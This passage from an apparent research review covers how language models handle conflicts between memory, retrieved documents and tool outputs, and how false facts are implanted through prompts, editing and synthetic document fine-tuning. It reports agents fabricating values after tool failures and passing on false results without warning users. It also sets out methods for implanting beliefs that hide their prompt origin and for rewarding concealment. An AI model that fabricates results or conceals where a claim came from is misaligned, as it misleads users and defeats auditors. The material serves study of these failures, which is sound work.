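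The weight is an exponent on the model's odds for its own answer. A model that favours its own answer by 9 to 1 and has a weight of 0.4 behaves as if its odds were 9^0.4, or about 2.4 to 1. If it otherwise treats a source with q = 0.8 correctly, it gives that source's answer a 62% chance instead of 31%, and wrongly switches to it. In this example, any weight below about 0.63 causes the same error.

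These proposals were not retrieved documents, and a model can check arithmetic in a way it cannot check a museum's opening year. However, the weights were also below 1 in word problems, logic and physics, so the underweighting isn't limited to arithmetic.

Models were especially easy to mislead with the mistakes they typically make themselves. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65.4% of the time and comparable wrong answers 6.4% of the time. Some of this difference is rational, since a Bayesian reader would also find an answer more credible if it already considered that answer plausible. Even so, a web page that repeats a common misconception can mislead a model more than one with a random misprint, because the misconception is likely to match an error the model picked up in training.

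Deferring too much to a source can still reduce accuracy less than ignoring it. Kawada and Kellis tested a source that was right 80% of the time and otherwise narrowly wrong. Over a range of question difficulty, always consulting the source was at most 9.5 points less accurate than consulting it only when this would help, while never consulting it was 18 to 35 points less accurate.

A program outside the model can also correct some of its deference to retrieved passages. Wu, Wu and Zou measured GPT-4o's confidence with and without the passage, ranked each score against others from the same condition, and kept the answer with the higher rank. In conflicts where one source was right, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. But the model also stuck to a wrong answer more often when the passage was right.

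### Where the preference comes from

A base model learns to choose between its memory and a document, although nobody trains it to. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, looked for the cause by training small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university and subject of study. The researchers tested whether a model could recall these facts, whether it could read the same kinds of facts from a paragraph about someone new, and which source it followed when a paragraph contradicted its training.

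When each document stated a fact only once, models learned to recall facts but not to read them from the input. The researchers then repeated each person's details in different words within a document. The model could now use the first mention to predict the second, and it learned to read facts from the input and later to recall them. When a paragraph in the input contradicted a fact the model had learned, the model always followed the paragraph, even when it assigned the learned fact a probability above 99%.

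That changed when the researchers replaced 1% of the values in the earlier paragraph with false ones and left the later paragraph correct. Copying from the earlier paragraph was now right at most about 99% of the time. As training continued and recall became more accurate than copying, the models began to prefer memory. This preference matches the odds rule when p exceeds q, and the models learned it from the errors in their training text.

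The models then became worse at using paragraphs about new people, and by the end of training they succeeded only 31.5% of the time, probably because they seldom needed to read. The decline was much smaller when the data was skewed, with a few people appearing very often and most appearing rarely. These models still had to read about the rare people, and they scored 84.0%. They came to follow memory for the most frequent people and the paragraph for the least frequent. Models trained on skewed data without inconsistency, by contrast, followed the paragraph however confident they were.

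Balanced use of both sources therefore required repetition, some inconsistency and skew together, all of which developers often try to remove when they clean training data. Too much inconsistency reduced reading, which fell to 57.4% when a tenth of the values were false. Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints, showed the same sequence during real pretraining. Its models first favoured the input and later memory, and the larger ones did so more strongly. This agrees with the explanation but doesn't test it, because nobody varied Pythia's data.

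Later training can reverse the preference. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights kept its memorised answer in 86.8% of conflicts before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and in 18.3% afterwards. In OLMo 7B the figure fell from 55.1% to 21.4%. Tuning changed neither the route by which each model had acquired the fact nor the kind of document that contradicted it. An auditor who tests only the base model could therefore be wrong about whether the finished assistant favours its memory or the document.

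Such training also affects which outside source a model favours. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presented the same claims as coming from either a user or a document. In the Llama 3 family, pretrained models relied somewhat more on users and instruction-tuned ones more on documents. In one comparison, the study's 27 models accepted a document's correct claim 90% of the time when their own answer was wrong, but kept a correct answer against a document's false claim only 31% of the time. The figures were 87% and 41% when the same claims were attributed to users, so the document label alone made the models more likely to accept a claim.

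### Facts that change over time

Retrieval is most useful for facts that have changed since training, such as who holds an office. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that these facts, along with disputed ones, are harder to override with a document than facts that never change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes changeability as the strongest and most consistent sign that a model will keep its answer despite a contradicting document, ahead of popularity. One proposed reason is that training text contains several answers to such questions, so the model's weights encode conflicting answers.

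An experiment with another benchmark, MuLan, found the opposite. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments and reproduced each result on its original data. On DynamicQA's questions, the chat version of Llama 2 switched to the document's answer for 72.5% of stable facts and 57.7% of changing ones. On MuLan's questions, it switched for 38.7% of stable facts and 52.4% of changing ones.

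Dey and colleagues then applied each study's method to the other's data. In MuLan's data, changing facts were easier to override with either method. In DynamicQA's data, they were harder to override in three of four models with MuLan's method. The choice of facts therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement, and DynamicQA's choice is open to question. It classified facts as changing based on how often Wikipedia's editors had revised them, but 1,369 of its 2,495 changing facts had an edit count of only two, compared with one for stable facts. Some of those edits may have been corrections, and some questions are about who directed a film, which does not change.

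Results also vary with model size. Among three sizes of Gemma 3, MuLan's changing facts were easier to override than stable ones only in the middle-sized model. Jeripity Venkata found that edit frequency predicted nothing after controlling for popularity, though most of those questions were about stable facts. It is therefore unclear whether changing facts resist correction.

An ideal reader should defer more to current documents on facts that change over time. Suppose a model was right about a kind of fact 90% of the time when its training ended, and a fifth of those facts have changed since. Its chance of being right is now 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If a current document is right 80% of the time, then when the two disagree and one of them is right, it is the document 61% of the time, up from 31% when training ended. A model that resists documents most on changing facts would therefore be resisting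 them where it has the most reason to defer.

A model sometimes gives an outdated answer even though the newer one is in its weights. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined such cases in four open models, where other prompts could draw out the newer answer. Putting a date before the question recovered the newer answer in 61–81% of these cases. For such facts, some apparent resistance to new information may be a failure to work out which date the question is about.

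### How much of a source's reliability retrieval passes on

The ClashEval results allow a rough estimate of how far the quality of a source determines the quality of the answer. Let d be the share of conflicts in which the document is right, counting only those where one of the two sources is. If a model follows right documents at rate a and keeps right memories at rate b, then

accuracy in conflicts = a × d + b × (1 − d)

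For GPT-4o, a was 0.903 and b was 0.327. Raising d from 50% to 95% would raise its accuracy from 61.5% to 87.4%, so each 10-point increase in document reliability adds about 5.8 points. For Claude Opus, it adds 3.2. A model that copied every document would gain 10 points. One that always picked the right source would gain nothing, because it would already be right every time. These estimates assume that wrong documents contain the same kinds of errors as ClashEval's.

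A lower figure is not always better. If documents were right in 95% of conflicts, always copying them would beat both models. The models' judgment helps when documents are often wrong. If documents were right in only 20% of conflicts, Opus would answer 65% correctly and GPT-4o 44%, compared with 20% for copying.

Models could guard against false documents by trusting some sources less. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, places and products, with an invented source attached to each table. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. Since training could not have supplied the answers, the models were responding to the type of source. This preference helps when the source label is genuine, but it also makes false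 claims more persuasive under an official-sounding name.

Models often switched to information from a less credible source when that information appeared more than once. Another document should add weight only if it is independent. Two independent documents, each with q = 0.8, have combined odds of 16 to 1, enough to outweigh a memory with odds of 9 to 1, but two copies of one document still have odds of 4 to 1, which is not enough. Schuster and colleagues used fine-tuning to reduce the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original source preferences.

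Conflicts are also less common in practice than in these tests. In work that Augenstein summarises, researchers collected real web evidence for checking claims and found that it seldom contradicted what models knew. Models were also more likely to accept this evidence than artificial documents. Most retrieved text therefore either agrees with what the model knows or covers something it doesn't know, in which case the model has no answer of its own that could reveal an error in the source.

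Retrieval can give a model access to a reliable source, but it provides only a limited check on an unreliable one. Even when a search finds a relevant passage, an auditor who knows only that a fact was retrieved can predict little about its reliability. The auditor also needs to know which source the passage came from, how well the model knew the subject, and what the prompt told the model to do with the text.

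## Tool results that are wrong or missing

A model can use tools to do calculations or query databases as well as to search for passages. It may call a tool several times before answering, and a call may return no usable data. Researchers mostly measure reliability in these cases by the accuracy of the final answer, or by how often the model repeats a false result or makes up a missing one.

Software usually reports an error when it receives a badly formed request, but a faulty tool may return a wrong result with no error message. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early study of such silent errors, gave five models arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator. The calculator changed a digit, the magnitude or the sign of the right answer. The models often copied the wrong number, and their accuracy fell far below their accuracy without a calculator. A short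 warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model reasoned step by step.

### The same agent with faithful, misleading or no evidence

Bad tool results reduce accuracy, as expected. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model with an unreliable tool would do better without one. They used an *agent*, a model that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. It had up to eight steps to search a set of Wikipedia pages, look up text in them and give an answer. The researchers changed only what the tool returned, keeping the prompt, the available actions and the method of picking tokens the same. Faithful results contained the requested evidence, while misleading ones contained paragraphs from other pages. In a third condition, the tool returned no evidence, so the agent had to rely on its memory.

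The main test was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page. Its F1 score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers on FEVER, a test of checking claims, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

| Test and model | Faithful | Misleading | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
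| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 4.7 | 22.3 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 2.8 | 52.7 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 11.0 | 67.1 |
| GSM8K with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 14.0 | 52.0 |

Misleading results were worse than no evidence in every row. GPT-4o scored 52.7 from memory but almost nothing with misleading results. It also used an average of 7.8 of its eight steps, which suggests that it kept searching for evidence it never found. Some of the drop may come from running out of steps rather than from relying on the misleading results.

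Misleading text could cause harm even when it was close to the subject. Qwen scored 9.5 when the search returned only related pages that lacked the evidence needed to answer the question. A better search engine raised its score to 54.9 when the results were faithful, but made no real difference when they were misleading.

However, the agent could recover when only the first search was misleading and later ones worked normally. Qwen then scored 39.1, well above the 22.3 it scored from memory. It could not recover this way with the broken calculator, which shifted whole-number results by about 10% and returned the same wrong number whenever the agent repeated a calculation. The calculator test and GPT-4o's test were both pilots with 100 questions each, so their scores are less precise than Qwen's on HotpotQA, which come from 300 questions.

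### How often a tool has to be right

These scores allow an estimate of how reliable a tool must be to be worth using. Suppose its results are faithful in a share f of runs and misleading in the rest. Let C be the agent's score with faithful results, M its score with misleading ones and N its score with no evidence. The tool beats memory when

f × C + (1 − f) × M > N

which means that

f > (N − M) / (C − M)

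On HotpotQA, Qwen breaks even if the search tool is faithful in about 44% of runs, which is (22.3 − 4.7) / (44.8 − 4.7). GPT-4o breaks even at about 79%, which is (52.7 − 2.8) / (65.8 − 2.8). A tool that is faithful in 60% of runs would therefore raise Qwen's average score from 22.3 to 28.8 and lower GPT-4o's from 52.7 to 40.6.

GPT-4o needs a more reliable tool than Qwen does because it performs better from memory. Faithful results raise GPT-4o's performance by only 13.1 points over memory alone, while misleading ones lower it by 49.9. For Qwen, the gain is 22.5 points and the loss is 17.6. The tool reliability needed to break even also depends on the task. For Qwen, it is 0.55 with the calculator and 0.77 on FEVER, where Qwen does well from memory.

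A good memory raises the break-even point only if the agent stops using its memory when a tool misleads it. If GPT-4o had kept half of its memory score in the runs where the tool misled it, its break-even point would be 0.67. If it had kept all of it, any tool that was sometimes faithful would be worth having. More capable agents don't seem to automatically keep using their memory when a tool is wrong. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave agents a graph neural network, a type of model that makes predictions from the links between items. Agents built on stronger language models adopted its output more completely. The harm from doing so did not shrink, because the stronger agents were giving up better answers of their own.

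The calculation assumes that every run is either entirely faithful or entirely misleading. Real tools often give a mixture, and Qwen's recovery after one bad search suggests that an occasional error does less harm than the calculation implies. The calculation also assumes that failures are equally likely on all questions. A search engine that fails mostly on obscure subjects would do less damage, because the model could rarely have answered those questions from memory.

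### Newer models and false results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models newer than GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, which both date from 2024. The models answered 418 questions using live web search, but another model rewrote the search results to support a chosen false answer. When this answer was plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, the models gave it 68.0% of the time on average. That fell to 12.6% when the false answer was taken from an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor.

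Some of this deference is reasonable, since search is often the best source for facts that change. But the models gave the plausible false answer to 56.4% of the questions they had answered correctly without search, and the rate was about the same for facts that never change. Without search, all 14 models named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, when given the altered results.

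The researchers also put 90 of the questions to four frontier models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When these models saw the plausible false answer, they gave it 49–59% of the time. When they saw it on questions they had answered correctly without search, they switched to it 33–40% of the time. The differences between the four models mean little with so few questions.

The published averages for six of the 14 models give a rough estimate of how often search must return correct results to beat the models' memory. These six answered 52.7% of the questions correctly without search and 94.2% with correct results. With false results they gave the false answer 75.4% of the time, so they were right at most 24.6% of the time. Search would therefore have to return correct results in at least 40% of runs, or 56% if the models were never right when given false results.

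Yang and colleagues also tested whether the same false information was more persuasive when it came from a tool. The table shows how often the six models adopted it.

| False information | From a tool | From the user | As background text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Output of a program | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The route made little difference for facts but a very large one for calculations. This may be because a model given a number in its prompt still does the calculation itself, whereas a model with a code tool leaves it to the program. The conditions also differed in whether the model could call a tool, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the label.

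A related test suggests that the effect varies by model. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) gave five small open models the same values both as tool results and as retrieved passages. Two models repeated wrong values 11 and 35 points less often when the values came as passages, and the other three showed no clear difference.

Models often pass on a false tool result even when their written reasoning mentions a problem with it. In the code test by Yang and colleagues, two Qwen models wrote out their reasoning in full. When they adopted a false number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88–96% of the time and contained the right number 64–73% of the time. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers with false content included a warning to the user. Someone who sees only the final answer will therefore usually get no sign of the conflict.

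### When the tool returns nothing usable

A tool can also reply without giving the model the information it asked for. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,024 such failures. Each question asks for a value that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of an invented bank account, and every call returns something unusable. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 688 questions that asked for information the tool was supposed to provide.

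The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool's reply did not support or gave a false reason for refusing to answer, such as a nonexistent privacy policy. The table shows results under a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the tool's result, with 86 questions per row.

| What the tool returned | Status reported by the tool | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
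| A server error | Error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | Success | 45.3% |
| Unreadable text in place of the value | Success | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | Success | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | Success | 14.0% |
| An empty result | Success | 8.1% |
| Data cut off before the value | Success | 3.5% |

When the tool reported an error, the model never invented a value. When it reported success but returned unusable data, an average of about 19% of the model's answers were dishonest. That 19% includes answers that repeated the unusable text, so the model made up a number less often than that. Telling a customer that the balance is "[REDACTED]" is bad, but it is less likely to mislead them than an invented amount.

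In longer tasks, an error message is less effective at preventing fabrication. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4, on tasks with real files and databases, and caused tool failures in 2,100 runs. When the operating system denied access to a file, the agents reported the failure honestly in 78.1% of runs but gave a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 15.3%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they gave such answers in 38.3% of runs. One agent read half of the rows in a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

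These failures occurred in somewhat different tasks, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a further test that changed only what the failed call returned. Fabrication occurred in 35.2% of runs when the call returned partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. The returned content therefore probably causes much of the difference.

Incomplete data led to few dishonest answers in the bank-account test but many in the revenue task. The bank-account data stopped before the requested value, so the gap was obvious, whereas a revenue table with missing rows can look complete. Fabrication thus seems to depend on whether the tool's reply could be mistaken for an answer. An auditor can learn much more from a log of what the tool returned than from a record that the model used a tool.

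Instructions can prevent many of these errors. Sethi and colleagues required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer, and explained when to report a failure. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Every result in the benchmark was unusable, so the experiment doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model reject good data.

Partial data is harder to guard against. Telling the four agents never to fabricate reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but did not help when data was missing. Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor that recalculated totals and checked whether the values in an answer appeared in the tool results. It reduced fabrication to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% with partial data. A total that correctly adds up only half of the rows passes both checks.

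### Too much trust and too little

Models can also rely on tools too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open models trained to write and run short programs while solving mathematical problems. A language model reviewed more than 32,000 of their solutions. In 40–60% of the wrong solutions, the reasoning contradicted the program's output, and in over half of the conflicts the model that wrote the solution followed its own reasoning.

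In one problem, a model had to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. It got 18 by reasoning, ran a program that returned the correct answer, 17, and then answered 18. Errors in which the model ignored a correct result made up at least 15% of wrong answers for every model and set of problems examined.

This does not mean that the models should always have followed the program, because they had written it themselves and a mistake in their reasoning could also have produced a mistake in the code. The percentages also cover only wrong answers, so they do not show how often the models ignored correct results overall.

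Xu and colleagues found that a model's confidence in its code helped to show when to trust the output. They averaged the probabilities of the code's tokens, then told the model to believe the result if the average was at least 0.96 and to reconsider it otherwise. Accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points on average. Much higher thresholds worked less well, as did much lower ones, which made the models trust nearly every result.

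The main difference from the search tests may be that the mathematical models had worked out their own answers. In Jeripity Venkata's tests with retrieved text, most of the models likewise followed a false sentence less often after they had stated an answer. Training and instructions may also contribute. The prompt for one family of the mathematical models let them choose whether to believe the program's output.

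Models are more likely to overtrust a tool when its result is plausible and hard to check. In the code test by Yang and colleagues, when the false number had the right sign, models adopted 20.5% of false results for addition and 64.4% for multiplication. Models can accept even a physically impossible result if they lack the skill to check it. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, accepted a tool's result for an impossible spatial arrangement.

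Training a model to be more sceptical of wrong tool results can also make it reject correct ones. Varlamov and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models. Before extra training, the models kept a correct answer against a wrong tool result in only 6.5–17.1% of cases, and followed a correct tool result in 86.0–93.1% of cases where their own answer was wrong. The researchers then fine-tuned them on examples of when to follow the tool and when not to. Mistral 7B kept its correct answers more often, by 41.8 percentage points, but followed correct tool results less often, by 27.6 points, so it had mostly learned to distrust tools. Gemma 2 9B improved on both measures, by 17.0 and 5.6 points, on questions it had not seen in this training.

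## False facts implanted by prompt, by editing and by synthetic documents

A model that repeats a false tool result may return to the right answer once the result is removed from its input. Some researchers want a false claim to last longer, for example to see how a model behaves when it takes an invented situation to be real. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) put the same false claims into the same model by three routes: a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the input), knowledge editing, and *synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF), which trains a model on thousands of machine-written documents that all treat the claim as true.

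The researchers compared the routes by *belief depth*, the degree to which a model treats an implanted claim like a fact it learned in pretraining. A deep belief affects related tasks and reasoning, survives challenge, and is represented inside the network much as genuine knowledge is. "Belief" is shorthand for this pattern and does not imply that models believe things as people do.

### How the claims reached the model

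The experiment used 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility. The knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's training text ends.

| Grade | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
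| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge of the world |

For each claim, the researchers used a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true, including background and consequences. They then implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model.

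To implant false facts by prompt, the researchers had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and used the most effective one. To implant them by knowledge editing, they used AlphaEdit, which can replace only one short association at a time, so they split each description into single-sentence edits.

For SDF, a language model planned document types, such as news articles and textbooks, then wrote and revised 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the model on both. Each synthetic document began with a short tag that the model was not trained to produce. This made the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

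### Using a claim and defending it

One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Three kinds of test checked whether a model used it:

- A downstream task asked for something that depends on the claim, such as code for a smart oven.
- A question about causal implications asked about a consequence without mentioning the claim, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs.
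- A rough estimate asked for a quantity several steps away, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out.

Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer better fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Both the prompted and the SDF models used most of the false claims in all three tests, although they did worse on egregious ones. The edited models mostly failed to use the false claims. Results for claims about events after the cutoff are less informative because the original model already leaned towards them. The researchers had created these claims by denying surprising real events, so the false version was often more plausible.

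AlphaEdit failed partly because its edits work best with a short subject and a short object, and a story about a referendum doesn't divide neatly into such pairs. Making many more edits per claim didn't consistently help. The result agrees with earlier evidence that edits rarely affect related facts, but it doesn't show how well AlphaEdit would have implanted a simpler claim.

The prompted and SDF models differed much more when challenged. In one test, the model was told that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that supported the claim. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up their claims in these tests, while SDF models kept most of theirs, again except for some egregious ones.

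The models' answers about a Kansas referendum show the difference. In August 2022, voters there rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. The implanted claim was that it had passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning about false training, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed and repeated the invented margin, while the prompted and edited models answered that voters had rejected it. In the error-finding test, the prompted model even recalled that 59% had voted against it, so the true result was still in its weights.

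Beliefs implanted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) could still be inconsistent. A model trained to believe in the inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Someone who tested the model only on calculations would have overestimated how firmly it held the claim.

Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position on a claim while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Existing training may not reward models for questioning what they have learned, so different training could change this result.

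SDF models might also just be pretending. To check, the researchers told the original model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but dropped the pretence when told to examine its own reasoning. The researchers also tested both models in situations where acting on the false claim would cause real harm. The pretending model acted on subtle and before-cutoff claims much less often than the SDF model did, so pretence is an unlikely explanation for the SDF results on those claims.

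### What probes found inside the network

Slocum and colleagues also trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. They trained the first probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. For most claims implanted by prompt or by SDF, except egregious ones, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. This probe therefore could not distinguish claims that a model would drop when challenged from claims that it would maintain.

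A stricter test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the model, and included in the test 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe could not succeed just by recognising that a fact came from synthetic documents.

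This linear probe detected most of the false facts, but it missed every SDF claim about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Detecting a claim does not prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was, and the synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do.

### Robust claims can be false

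False claims implanted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) were robust. Their robustness depended on how many documents there were, how consistently they supported the claim and how varied they were. Implanting most claims took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, greater variety hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but made the model much better at using the claim in reasoning. Varied text about a true fact should have the same effect.

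The apparent quality of the source made little difference. Slocum and colleagues replaced the invented people and institutions in the documents with well-known ones, and in another version removed them. Neither change had a clear effect on the model's belief. They also put a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. Even a longer notice that identified the false parts weakened belief only in egregious claims.

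The models could recognise these documents as false when asked about them directly, but during training they either didn't use this ability or learned the claims despite it. By contrast, the models that Schuster and colleagues tested responded to source labels in their input. Information about a source may therefore influence a model when it appears in the prompt but have little effect when it appears in the training data.

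One kind of warning did prevent the model from adopting a false claim. The researchers trained a model on conversations whose system prompt gave the false story and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer acted on the claim. They suggest the training had changed how the model played a role without changing its ordinary answers.

All this limits what an auditor can learn by challenging a model. Suppose a model has learned 100 claims from documents, 80 of them true, and when challenged it maintains 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones. Of the 90 claims that survive, 72 are true, which is still 80%, so the auditor has learned nothing about which claims to trust. If the false claims were egregious and only 30% of them survived, 72 of the 78 survivors would be true, or 92%. Challenging a model is therefore most useful for exposing false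 claims that contradict much of what it has already learned, which are the errors people are most likely to notice anyway.

Plausibility also accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in most measures of belief depth across the 24 claims implanted by SDF. The researchers measured plausibility as the probability that the model, before training, gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. Two claims implanted by the same route, with the same number of documents, could therefore differ greatly in belief depth.

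New evidence in the input could overturn even robust claims. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, SDF models gave up their false claims much more often than they did in debates. But a search result that supported the false version changed the original model's answers just as easily.

### Training a model to treat its prompt as knowledge

SDF needs a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt, a method they call *prompt-conditioned SDF*. In training, each synthetic document follows a system prompt containing the claim that the document supports, and the model learns to predict the document but not the prompt. In testing, the tags contain a claim the model has not trained on.

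The original model, Qwen3-8B, sometimes followed such a claim but almost always cited the prompt as the source. Sutradhar and Roger therefore counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt or the tags, even in its reasoning. On simple questions about unseen claims, this *belief rate* was 0.09 for the original model and 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts. It rose roughly logarithmically with the number of training facts.

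The training therefore removed a useful clue to where a claim had come from. A trained Qwen model, given a prompt stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, wrote in its reasoning "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates". A trained OLMo model, when presented with Apple's real history, invented a street address in Seattle and said that a rebranding explained the company's connection to Cupertino. A reader of either response would probably conclude that the model had learned the claim in training.

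The unseen claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which may have made them easier to believe. After 4,000 training facts, the belief rate was about 0.76 on the researchers' own claims but about 0.6 on false claims from two public datasets. Model size may also matter, since Qwen3.6-27B followed about 90% of the claims after training but usually still mentioned the prompt, which kept its belief rate at or below 0.2.

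The trained models were also more likely to keep a false claim when challenged. When the prompt contained a false claim and the user rebutted it twice, the original model still held the claim in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% after prompt-conditioned SDF. Models trained with SDF on the particular claim held it even more often. The 0.6% figure comes from a small model, but it fits the collapse of prompted claims in Llama 3.3 70B.

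Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on a claim without mentioning the prompt. The share of conversations in which it held a claim rose to 55%, and on some tests it matched models trained with SDF on that claim. However, the reward was nearly the same as the measure of belief, so a model could earn it by learning not to mention the prompt, without treating the claim any differently. In an earlier run, the belief rate reached 100% after the model had almost stopped writing out its reasoning. They therefore warn that training a model on one of their measures makes their evaluations harder to trust.

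As a check on behaviour, they used a *Jacobian lens*, which converts the activity in a middle layer into the words it would tend to produce at the end of the network. They counted how many of the ten most strongly indicated tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". The table gives the average count in the middle layers just after each model had read a claim.

| Model | Claim it read | Falsity words |
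|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one claim | That false claim | 0.006 |
| SDF on one claim | Other false claims | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True, between the tags | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False, between the tags | 0.013 |

The prompt-conditioned model showed almost no sign of recognising the tagged claims as false. Training could have made the lens inaccurate, so the researchers fitted a new lens to each trained model, and the result held.

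The training also reduced the count of falsity words on another set of false statements, placed in the prompt without tags, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained models. Some of the low counts for tagged claims may therefore reflect a general loss of the signal for falsity. The counts did not predict which claims the prompt-conditioned model would keep under challenge. After reinforcement learning they were moderately predictive, and claims with more falsity words survived less often. The lens supports the view that the model was not internally rejecting the claims, but it cannot show that the model held them as it holds genuine knowledge.

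### Side effects on other knowledge

Implanting a claim can change what a model accepts about unrelated things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 invented entities, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave them an average probability of 0.8% of being real. After synthetic document finetuning (SDF) on a single false claim, that average rose to 34.3%, while the average for real entities stayed at about 95%. The gap between real and invented entities narrowed from 93.8 to 62.0 percentage points. Prompt-conditioned SDF narrowed it less, to 84.2 points.

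Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call this problem *reality drift*. They used SDF to give models hidden behaviours, such as a tendency to favour animal welfare, and the training documents mentioned invented companies and products. Qwen3-14B then also became more likely to treat famous fiction as real. The probability it gave that the Tyrell Corporation, from *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53%, and the probability for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%.

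These models were trained without the tag that Slocum and colleagues used. Adding it cut the average probability for made-up entities from 58.8% to 27.7%, but also weakened the behaviour that the documents were meant to teach. The published figures for reality drift may therefore be higher than a more careful training method would produce.

SDF may also blur the internal difference between true and false statements. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes a test on two small Llama 3 models. A probe scored each statement from 0 to 1, and the test measured the gap between the average scores of plainly true and plainly false statements. In the 8-billion-weight model, the gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after SDF on one of three false claims. Fitting a new probe after training did not remove the effect.

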